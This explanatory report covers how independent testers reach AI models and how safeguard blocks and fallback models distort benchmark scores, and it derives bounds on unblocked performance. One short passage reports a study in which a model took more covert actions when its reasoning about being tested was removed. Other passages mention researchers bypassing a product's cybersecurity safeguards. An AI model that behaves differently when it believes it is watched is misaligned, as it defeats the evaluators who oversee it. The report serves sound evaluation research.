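# Testing AI models through public endpoints, before release, and without safeguards: what each kind of access lets independent testers claim

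## In what ways can an outside tester reach a model?

A large language model is a program that responds to written requests by producing text and, increasingly, by carrying out tasks on a computer. The companies that build the most capable models test them before release, for instance to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. People outside those companies run such tests too, but they rarely have as much access as the company's own staff, and what they can conclude depends a good deal on the access they get.

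Most leading commercial models are closed. The developer keeps the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which make up the model) on its own servers, and everyone else sends text in and gets text back. The address any paying customer uses to do this is a public endpoint. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They place most outside testing at this public level, with a few pilots that had deeper access.

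### From training run to product

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Most of the information the model can later give about chemistry or viruses comes from this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. An outside tester could receive the base model, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), or only some facts about the training data, such as which topics the developer filtered out. But until recently, outside tests often used the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

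The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. A helpful-only model has had the first kind of training but not the second. Developers mix the two kinds, so a helpful-only model may be a separate branch rather than an earlier stage of the public model. A tester can query it like any other model if the developer offers it.

The deployed product includes more than the trained model. The developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. It may also add classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts or answers and can block them. In some products, a blocked request goes to a fallback, a different and usually weaker model that answers in place of the one the customer asked for. The developer also monitors use and can cut off accounts that look abusive. It could give a tester the same model with the classifiers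 switched off, show the tester the classifiers' decisions, or let the tester read the system prompt. When the developer allows any of this before the public can use the model, the tester has pre-release access.

"Safeguards" here means everything that keeps a deployed model from giving harmful help, including refusal training. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the word similarly. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the filters, monitors and other protections applied around a model. By that definition, a model "without safeguards" may still refuse many questions.

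### One question sent to three places

Suppose a tester sends the same biology question to a public endpoint, an endpoint with the filters off, and a helpful-only model. The answer would help a vaccine laboratory and might also help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus.

A good answer from the public endpoint shows that any customer could get it. A refusal or a block shows only that the safeguards stopped this wording on this attempt, not whether the model could have answered well. Unless the developer labels its blocks, the tester may not be able to tell whether a classifier intervened or the model declined.

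Turning off the filters leaves the model's refusal training in place. If the model now gives a good answer to a prompt that was blocked at the public endpoint, then it has the knowledge and the filters caused the block. If it refuses, then its own training would have stopped this wording without a classifier, but the tester still doesn't know whether the model could have answered.

The helpful-only model gives the best evidence of whether the capability exists. A correct answer shows that it does, and a wrong one is some evidence that it doesn't, though a better prompt might have drawn out a correct one. Neither answer shows what the public could obtain. Developers often report both pre-mitigation results (scores without safeguards) and post-mitigation results (scores with them). A real test would use many questions and ask each one repeatedly, since a model can give different answers to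 the same question.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, used nearly the same three steps to record the deepest access that developers had given outsiders. OpenAI had provided all three. Google DeepMind had gone as far as switching off the filters for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported giving a "helpful-only" or base model. The institute recorded that Anthropic gave early snapshots to two testers, but did not place this access on the scale. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers. The top step groups helpful-only models with base models, although the two respond to questions quite differently.

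### Three things a test can measure

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition of capability, on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition separates having a capability (competence) from showing it (performance). A model that refuses every question in a biology exam has performed badly, but its competence remains unknown.

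Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, and it can change results substantially. OpenAI's playbook cites a test of simulated cyberattacks by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result is a lower bound on capability. Testers can best measure capability with a helpful-only model, no filters, good tools, many attempts and, ideally, permission to train the model further.

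Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that could explain how to develop a bioweapon but refrains. Propensities can also lower scores that seem to measure only ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A strongly risk-averse model will take the certain $10 and do worse than it could have, however good its arithmetic is.

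The obvious version to use for a propensity test is the one that people will use, because a helpful-only model has had some of the relevant tendencies left out of its training. But watching that version's behaviour may not be enough, since models sometimes recognise a test and act differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model in which researchers edited the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. When they removed the passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A tester with an ordinary account could not have run that experiment, so Apollo Research asks for access to the raw chain of thought and the model's internal states. It also asks for reduced-safeguard versions, to look for tendencies that safety training has suppressed but not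 removed. A helpful-only model is therefore also useful for comparison, though it is a poor guide to how the released version behaves.

Safeguard strength is how much effort it takes to get harmful help from the deployed product. The public endpoint is well suited to measuring it because this test is meant to include the filters and refusals that would distort a capability score. Testers who can also see how a classifier scored each prompt will find its weak spots faster than those who see only blocks. OpenAI argues that a claim about resistance to expert misuse requires testing with the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, since a few simple prompts would support only a weaker claim.

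OpenAI's playbook sorts test claims into capability, safeguard performance and comparison between models. A footnote sets propensity aside as needing more work, which seems fair because the methods are unsettled.

### Who does the testing

Governments have set up institutes to test AI models, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the defence think tank RUSI. Non-profit evaluators include METR, which studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which concentrates on biology. Irregular, a commercial firm, specialises in cybersecurity tests. Benchmark companies publish rankings of many models and can do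 much of their work as paying customers. Academics also usually start with the public endpoint. Institutes and specialist evaluators are the most likely to get access beyond that, at the developer's discretion.

### A scale for access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a common vocabulary for describing outside testers' access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time.

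The terms for access to a model come from software testing. With black-box access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs. With grey-box access, the tester sees or changes some internals, for example by reading log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the tester's own examples. Some developers sell a public fine-tuning service that trains a closed model on a customer's examples without giving the customer the weights. With white-box access, the tester can see and change everything, including activations, the internal values a model computes on the way to an answer.

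Deeper access can give a tester a more exact measurement from fewer queries. Say a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question 10% of the time. A black-box tester who asks 100 times will get an estimate with a standard error of about three percentage points, since √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03. If the model answers without reasoning first, a tester who can see the log-probabilities can read the 10% from a single query.

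A developer can give testers information about the training data, the deployment settings, its own test results and the safeguards. It may share full internal reports and transcripts, or it may offer only an attestation, which is a formal statement of fact that the tester cannot check. OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels and match these to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

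| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Adds full activations, custom training objectives, direct access to classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Adds tool and sampling settings, detailed account of internal test methods | Adds make-up of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
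| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 gives testers more than its description, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. A tester with only a public account has no level on the scale, because Charnock and colleagues class that as no access before deployment. Many pre-release tests would also fall short of AL1, if only because they give testers too little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. At the top of the scale, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Some newer arrangements are hard to place on the scale. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one that gives a METR team employee-like access, which makes its members embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer's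 offices or systems.

The levels also leave out zero data retention, under which the developer does not store testers' prompts or the model's answers. Without it, private test questions could end up in a later model's training data and inflate its score.

### The same words for different access

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in the same month as Charnock and colleagues' paper and shares two authors with it, but it classifies several kinds of access differently from their scale.

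| What the tester gets | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Chain of thought | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the tester's own data | Grey-box | Outside-the-box |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Full activations | White-box | White-box |

Brundage and colleagues also put source code, training data and company documents in the separate "outside-the-box" category. The helpful-only model can reasonably be classed as black-box or outside-the-box. It is black-box because the tester only sends and receives text, exactly as at a public endpoint. But the developer has to make or unlock it specially, which is a reason to group it with the internal documents. "Black-box" describes how much of a model's workings a tester can see but doesn't specify which model was tested. In the biology example,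 a report that mentions only "black-box access" could therefore refer to the public endpoint, where a refusal hides the capability, or to the helpful-only model, where it mostly doesn't.

Other schemes define the levels of access differently. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds a fourth level, "de facto white-box", for testers who can run any process on a model but can't copy it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an accident, grey-box access covers logs and system prompts but excludes the model's internals. Hurel and colleagues use the names AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but move raw chain of thought up to AL2, so a developer that grants access to it could report a different level depending on which paper it cites.

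## What happens to a score when safeguards block some of the questions?

A benchmark score is normally the percentage of questions that a model gets right. At a public endpoint, a classifier blocks some requests, so the tester has to decide how to score the unanswered questions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, this decision determined whether the model ranked second or 94th on one science test.

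### One model under two names

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and sold Fable 5 to everyone with extra classifiers around it. The classifiers detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Anthropic prioritized wide coverage over precision so that it could launch sooner, and as a result the classifiers block more harmless requests.

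Mythos 5 has had the same training as Fable 5, so it is not a helpful-only model. In the biology example, it would be the endpoint with the filters off.

The effect of a block depends on how the request was sent. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to a fallback model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Software that uses the API (the interface for sending requests from a program) gets no answer by default, only a category of reason for the refusal, but its developer can switch on a fallback that runs on Anthropic's servers. So a tester who kept the default setting got no answers to blocked questions, while one who switched on the fallback got some answers from a different model.

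### Three scores from the same answers

Suppose a test has 60 maths questions and 40 biology questions, and a classifier blocks all the biology questions. The model gets 42 of the maths questions right. Without the classifier, it would also have got 38 of the biology questions right and scored 80%. The tester can't see that score and has three ways to score the test.

Counting every block as a failure gives a score of 42%, which is how often a customer with no fallback would get a correct answer. That score is much too low as a measure of capability, because it assumes the model can't answer any biology questions correctly.

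The tester could instead let a fallback model answer the blocked questions. If the fallback gets 36 of the 40 biology questions right, the blended score is 78%, which is what a customer with the same fallback would get. That is close to 80% only because the fallback is nearly as good at biology as the tested model. The fallback gave almost half of the correct answers, but the score is reported under the tested model's name alone.

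Dropping the blocked questions gives 42 out of 60, or 70%, which measures how well the model does on the questions that aren't blocked. It would be a fair estimate of the unblocked score if the classifier had blocked questions at random, but here it blocked the model's better subject, so 70% is too low. If the model had been able to answer only 10 of the biology questions, its unblocked score would have been 52%, and 70% would have been 18 points too high.

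A little algebra shows how much the tester really knows. Let r be the share of questions that the safeguards blocked, and z the share of all questions that the model itself answered correctly. Let c be the fraction of the blocked questions that the model would have got right. Then

unblocked score = z + r × c

The tester doesn't know c, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the unblocked score lies between z and z + r, or between 42% and 82% in the example. Each scoring rule in effect sets c to a guessed value. Counting blocks as failures sets c to 0, using a fallback model sets c to that model's accuracy on the blocked questions, and dropping the blocked questions sets c to the tested model's accuracy on the rest, z / (1 − r).

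The width of the range is r, the share of questions blocked. A longer test with the same share of blocks would reduce the sampling error but not narrow this range. If a tester publishes only the blended score and r, readers can't tell how many correct answers came from the fallback. The unblocked score could then be up to r above or below the blended score, so the range is twice as wide.

### What testers did with Fable 5

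Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company that tested Fable 5 before release, used the fallback and published blended scores. Fable 5 came first with 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. The fallback answered about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, Fable 5 scored 53%, with the fallback answering 9% of tasks.

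Those two figures mean the unblocked score on Humanity's Last Exam could be anywhere from 44% to 62%. Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools, which is within that range. Much of the six-point gap may come from differences in test setup, because Opus 4.8 also scored higher in Anthropic's test (49.8%) than in the other one, where it was more than seven points behind Fable 5. The bounds don't apply directly to the index because some of its parts aren't simple percentages of correct answers.

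The benchmark company Vals AI also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback, because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Vals AI published a second set of scores with refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that this lowered the GPQA score to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th.

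These two scores also show roughly how much the classifiers blocked. Opus 4.8 added correct answers on 37.6% of the questions, so it must have received at least that share, and at most the 44.4% that Fable 5 didn't get right by itself. The unblocked score could therefore be anything from 55.6% to at least 93.2%, which is too wide a range to be very useful. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. The score with refusals as failures was thus a very poor guide to the model's knowledge of science. The blended score was a good guide because Opus 4.8 also does well on these questions, and must have answered at least 85% of the blocked ones correctly.

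The same rule change barely lowered the overall Vals Index, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who checked only that score would have concluded that refusals didn't matter.

Anthropic could compare scores with and without safeguards because it had both versions of the model, which outside testers did not. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos 5 (without the safeguards) scored 88.0%, Fable 5 (with them) scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. An outsider who knew only the 84.3% and the 20.9% could have concluded only that the unblocked score was between 63.4% and 100%. The Mythos 5 score allows a closer estimate of the fallback's effect. If chance differences between runs are ignored, the 3.7-point loss came from about a fifth of the attempts, so Mythos 5 would have scored about 18 points higher than the fallback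 on those attempts.

The two versions score almost the same on tests that rarely trigger the classifiers. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. But Anthropic's summary table gives some results for only one version, so a reader who assumes a Mythos 5 score applies to the product on sale may be wrong by several points in cybersecurity or biology.

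### Which questions go missing

The case against dropping blocked questions depends on how selective the blocks are. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested this with 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight school and university subjects in MMLU, an older benchmark. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43.

| Subject | Blocked out of 15 |
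|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifiers block school biology more often than virology, but the difference in block rates between the life sciences and mathematics is far too large to be chance. Dropping the blocked questions would remove school biology entirely from a test of eight subjects.

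LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes the same problem in research tasks. The biology software company ran the successor model, Fable 5.1, 10,552 times across its benchmarks. The model never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish, and seldom refused to write data-processing scripts. It nearly always refused work on pathogens, and refused some human genome analyses with less clear risks. On a therapeutics benchmark it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that the model's scores were hard to compare with Claude Opus 5's because the samples of answered tasks were small and differed in difficulty, so it described individual tasks instead.

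An agent's harness, the program that passes the model instructions and carries out its commands, also affects which questions the model refuses. On one LatchBio benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. If one tester used Pi, another used Claude Code, and both dropped the refusals, they would be scoring the same model on different sets of tasks.

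Scores on longer tasks are also harder to interpret because safeguards can block the model partway through. Outside biosecurity, most of the refusals in LatchBio's runs came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the result reflects the work of both models. Scoring it as a failure ignores what Fable did, while scoring it as a success credits Fable with the fallback's work.

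Blocks can also be hard to detect. In *PeerRank · Run “Mondial”* (2026), a small test by the software vendor MemClaw, four of Fable 5's eighty answers came back empty, and the API logged them as successful. The judges gave the blanks about 1 out of 10. Without those scores, Fable 5's average would have been roughly 8.8, enough for first place. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) reports strong results on security tasks with Fable 5 in the code editor Cursor. The company saw no sign of a fallback to Opus 4.8 but had not tested its detection well enough to rule one out. Without a reliable count of blocks, a tester doesn't know r and can't calculate the bounds.

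### The bounds at work

Vals AI published everything the calculation needs for Fable 5.1, which was released in September 2026. Its tests used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. *Claude Fable 5.1* (Vals AI, 2026) gives a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if every task where a fallback helped counts as a failure. The total was 267 tasks, three times the benchmark's 89, presumably because Vals AI ran each one three times. A fallback helped on 23 of the 267.

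Fable 5.1 solved 211 of the 267 tasks (79.03%) alone. A fallback helped to solve 16 of the 23 blocked tasks, which raised the total to 227 (85.02%). Without safeguards, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of those 23, so its unblocked score lies between 79.0% (211/267) and 87.6% (234/267).

The same calculation for SRE Bench, where a fallback assisted on most tasks, gives a very different picture.

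| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks with help from a fallback | 23 | 195 |
| Score with those tasks as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score with fallback | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score with those tasks dropped | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Bounds on the unblocked score | 79.0% to 87.6% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, the choice of scoring rule moves the score by seven or eight points, and the bounds are narrow enough to support some comparisons. A rival that scored 90% in the same set-up, with no blocks, would be ahead however Fable 5.1 might have done on the 23 blocked tasks. On SRE Bench, the highest of the three scores is almost four times the lowest, and the bounds are too wide to rule out much. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, but only 32 of the 195 assisted tasks were solved. The blocked tasks may have been harder, or the fallbacks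 may have been worse at them. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help to separate these explanations by showing whether one group was harder for the same model.

The bounds leave out ordinary sampling error, which would be about two and a half percentage points (one standard error) for 267 independent attempts. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The bounds also apply to only one test set-up. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 91.4% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback, which is above Vals AI's upper bound. The two results are compatible because a different harness or different settings can change a model's score on the same tasks.

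Finally, the calculation works only if safeguards block requests openly. If a safeguard made the model's answers worse without blocking them, as an early version of one Fable 5 safeguard did, the tester would count the worsened answers as the model's own, so the unblocked score could be higher than z + r.

### The figures that don't add up

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long professional tasks, such as producing instructions for a cutting machine, and checks most of the results automatically. Claude Code with Fable 5 fully completed 22.0% of the tasks, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed 24.0% with GPT-5.5. Any switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code happened automatically and appeared only in a separate log entry, so the testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

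*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the results of that search. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. The article also puts the share of refused tasks at about 35%. But if Opus 4.8 had taken over on 35% of tasks, the combined pass rate would be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

and the published figure is 22.0%. To reach 22.0%, the share of tasks that went to Opus 4.8 would have to be about 15%. The main results table in the paper by Sun and colleagues confirms the 22.0% and the 24.0% but does not divide them by which model answered, so it doesn't settle the question. The 35% may include refusals that did not lead to a switch. The difference could also be small change from averaging over several runs, since one percentage point is only about a task and a half out of the 152 in the public set.

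The result can't show whether GPT-5.5 or the model behind Fable 5 is better at these tasks. If Opus 4.8 took over on 15% of tasks, the score of the model behind Fable 5 with nothing blocked would be between about 19% and 35%. If it took over on 35%, the score would be between about 15% and 50%. GPT-5.5's 24.0% is inside both ranges.

The testers also compared the models on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of them and Fable 5 passed 22.8%. If testers drop questions, this is the right way to do it, because both models are then scored on the same ones. But the result covers only the kinds of work that Anthropic's classifiers allowed, and a one-point gap on so few tasks could easily be due to chance.

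### How testers scored later models

Fable 5.1 has the same relation to Mythos 5.1 as Fable 5 had to Mythos 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their system card. Artificial Analysis again tested the public version with fallback, but it reported the amount of fallback as a share of output tokens (about 4%) rather than a share of tasks, as it had for Fable 5 (about 8%). These figures don't show that blocks became half as common, because a multiple-choice question and a long coding session each count as one task, but the coding session may use hundreds of times as many tokens. Calculating the bounds requires the share of tasks.

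Claude Opus 5, which came out between the two, has narrower safeguards, and biology questions do not trigger its fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on a revised version of the Intelligence Index, against 60 for "Fable 5 with fallback". The label is helpful because it makes clear that Opus 4.8's answers contributed to the 60. The one-point lead therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is more capable than the model behind Fable 5.

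Other developers' scores raise the same question. Google DeepMind ran Gemini 4 Argon on Agents' Last Exam with the safety filters on, according to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*. Readers can tell from this which product Google tested, but not how many tasks the filters blocked. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had given OpenAI the second-ranked model on the Artificial Analysis index. To judge from such a rank whether one model is more capable than another, readers would need to know what share of tasks each model's safeguards blocked and how the blocked tasks were scored.

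### Is the blended score the useful one?

Customers can't buy Mythos 5, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone should estimate its score from Fable's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the classifiers describes a version the public can't reach, and that testers should report how much capability users receive. This is mostly right for someone choosing a model to buy, because a hospital or a law firm gains nothing from abilities that a classifier will always keep it from using.

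Even so, the blended score applies only to customers who have the fallback switched on. Software that uses the API's default settings gets no answer after a block, so the realistic score for its users is the one that counts refusals as failures.

A blended score is also accurate only for customers who ask the same mix of questions as the benchmark. Anthropic expected fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, Artificial Analysis saw it in about 8% of tasks, and LatchBio got no answer to 93 of 100 tasks on its therapeutics benchmark. A drug researcher and an accountant will get quite different service, so scores by subject would help them more than a better average. A blended score also doesn't stay valid for long, since the developer can retune the classifiers at any time. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a fall of about ten points on a software benchmark after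 Anthropic added a new classifier.

The argument fails for questions about danger, because someone who gets past the classifiers or steals the weights has the unblocked model. A government that wants to know how fast AI is improving at cyberattacks also needs the unblocked score, since a blended score would mainly measure the fallback. If the classifiers blocked every question, the score reported for the model would be exactly the fallback's.

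ProgramBench comes close to that case. It asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, which Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block. Anthropic published results for Mythos 5 (84% to 93%, depending on the number of working sessions) and for Opus 4.8 (79% to 88%), but none for Fable 5. A blended score would have been Opus 4.8's result reported as Fable 5's, and counting the blocks as failures would have given a score near zero for a model that can do most of the work.

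Testers can serve readers who need different scoring rules by publishing the number of blocked tasks, the number the model solved alone and the score with fallback, as Vals AI did for Fable 5.1. A buyer can then use the score with fallback, and a risk assessor can calculate bounds on the model's own score.

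## Is the model behind a public endpoint the one its name suggests?

A model name is only text that a tester puts in a request. The company that runs the endpoint decides what handles the request: a set of weights, a system prompt, classifiers, perhaps a fallback, and the software that runs them. The company can change most of these without changing the name.

Some names identify a specific set of weights. OpenAI's "gpt-5-2025-08-07", for example, includes a date and normally refers to one saved version. DeepSeek has used "deepseek-chat" for several models in turn, so a score under that name means little without the date of the test. Even a dated name doesn't identify which classifiers were running, since the developer can retune them without changing the model.

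### Fable 5's first two months

Fable 5's safeguards changed three times in two months while its name stayed the same. At launch on June 9, 2026, the classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity blocked requests openly, but the safeguards against helping to build frontier AI models were designed to be hidden. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage about them that Anthropic has since removed from the system card. According to that passage, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make the model less effective by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) or fine-tuning a small number of its parameters. The user would still get an answer, but with fine-tuning it would come from a slightly different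 model under the same name.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sent 250 typical requests would have had a 7% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once (1 − 0.9997²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.07). A benchmark of AI research tasks would have triggered it much more often. Because nothing would have marked the weakened answers, testers could not have counted them, and the benchmark score for Fable 5 could have been too low by an unknown amount.

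AI researchers objected immediately. On June 10 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and it recorded the change in the system card's changelog the next day. In an explanation that thezvi also quotes, the company said that an invisible safeguard can be narrow and seldom affect harmless requests, while a visible one has to block more widely because people can probe it and learn to get around it. That is a trade-off for customers, but visible safeguards are clearly better for measurement.

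The second change followed a suspension. On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew both models for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It also warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

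On BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 because nine of the twelve tasks went to another model and BridgeBench scored all nine as zero. Full marks on the other three tasks would give an unweighted average of only 25.0, so BridgeBench must weight its tasks unequally or count something else as well. Fable 5 probably did well on the three tasks it handled, so the fall mostly reflects the classifier and the scoring rule.

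Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. On August 7, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that loosened these safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The reduction on a benchmark could be very different, because everyday health questions and school biology should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback.

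A virology benchmark might therefore trigger almost as many blocks in August as in June. Its blended score could still change, because the fallback had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic's apps fall back to the most recent Opus model, so each new Opus can change the score that testers report for Fable.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Developers sometimes publicise results from a version that the public doesn't get. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The version on the site was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and people couldn't download it. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but not prominently. When the site's operators added the released version, it came 32nd. Because Meta had published the weights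 of the released version, outsiders could run it and compare its answers with those on the site. With a closed model, they can make this comparison only if the developer offers both versions.

Testers can also have good reasons to use a different version. Anthropic's expert red-teaming and trials on biological and chemical weapons used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5, because refusals would have hidden some of the model's ability. In a footnote, Anthropic says it didn't directly compare this version with the final Mythos 5 but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That seems plausible, but readers have to take it on trust. The automated tests related to novel weapons used the final model, so one chapter of the system card contains results from two versions. Outside testers face the same problem when they have little time before launch and the developer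 is still changing the model.

### What resellers serve

A tester who buys access through a reseller has to trust the reseller as well as the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. The study identified 17 of these services, whose endpoints appeared in 187 research papers.

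Zhang and colleagues then checked 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, so not every mismatch was a downgrade. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the tool, which was wrong 4% of the time when they tried it on endpoints they had set up themselves.

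A correct match didn't guarantee the same behaviour either. All three services' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why, though different settings might explain it, such as a limit that cut the model's reasoning short. In one test of attempts to get around safety training, the official Gemini endpoint scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' endpoints about 0.67, so a researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

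### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

Statistical tests can detect many such substitutions. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the tester repeatedly sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the two samples of answers. A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so the test has to allow for that variation.

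It does this by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token, and averaging over many pairs of answers:

D = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the endpoint) − 2 × (average match between the two)

Suppose two 50-token answers from the reference have the same token at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the endpoint. If an answer from the reference and one from the endpoint also match at 12 positions on average, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, which shows no sign of a difference. If they match at only 8, D is 12 + 12 − 16 = 8.

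Chance alone can also make D larger than zero. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle each prompt's answers into two random groups, recalculate D, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the endpoint and the reference differ.

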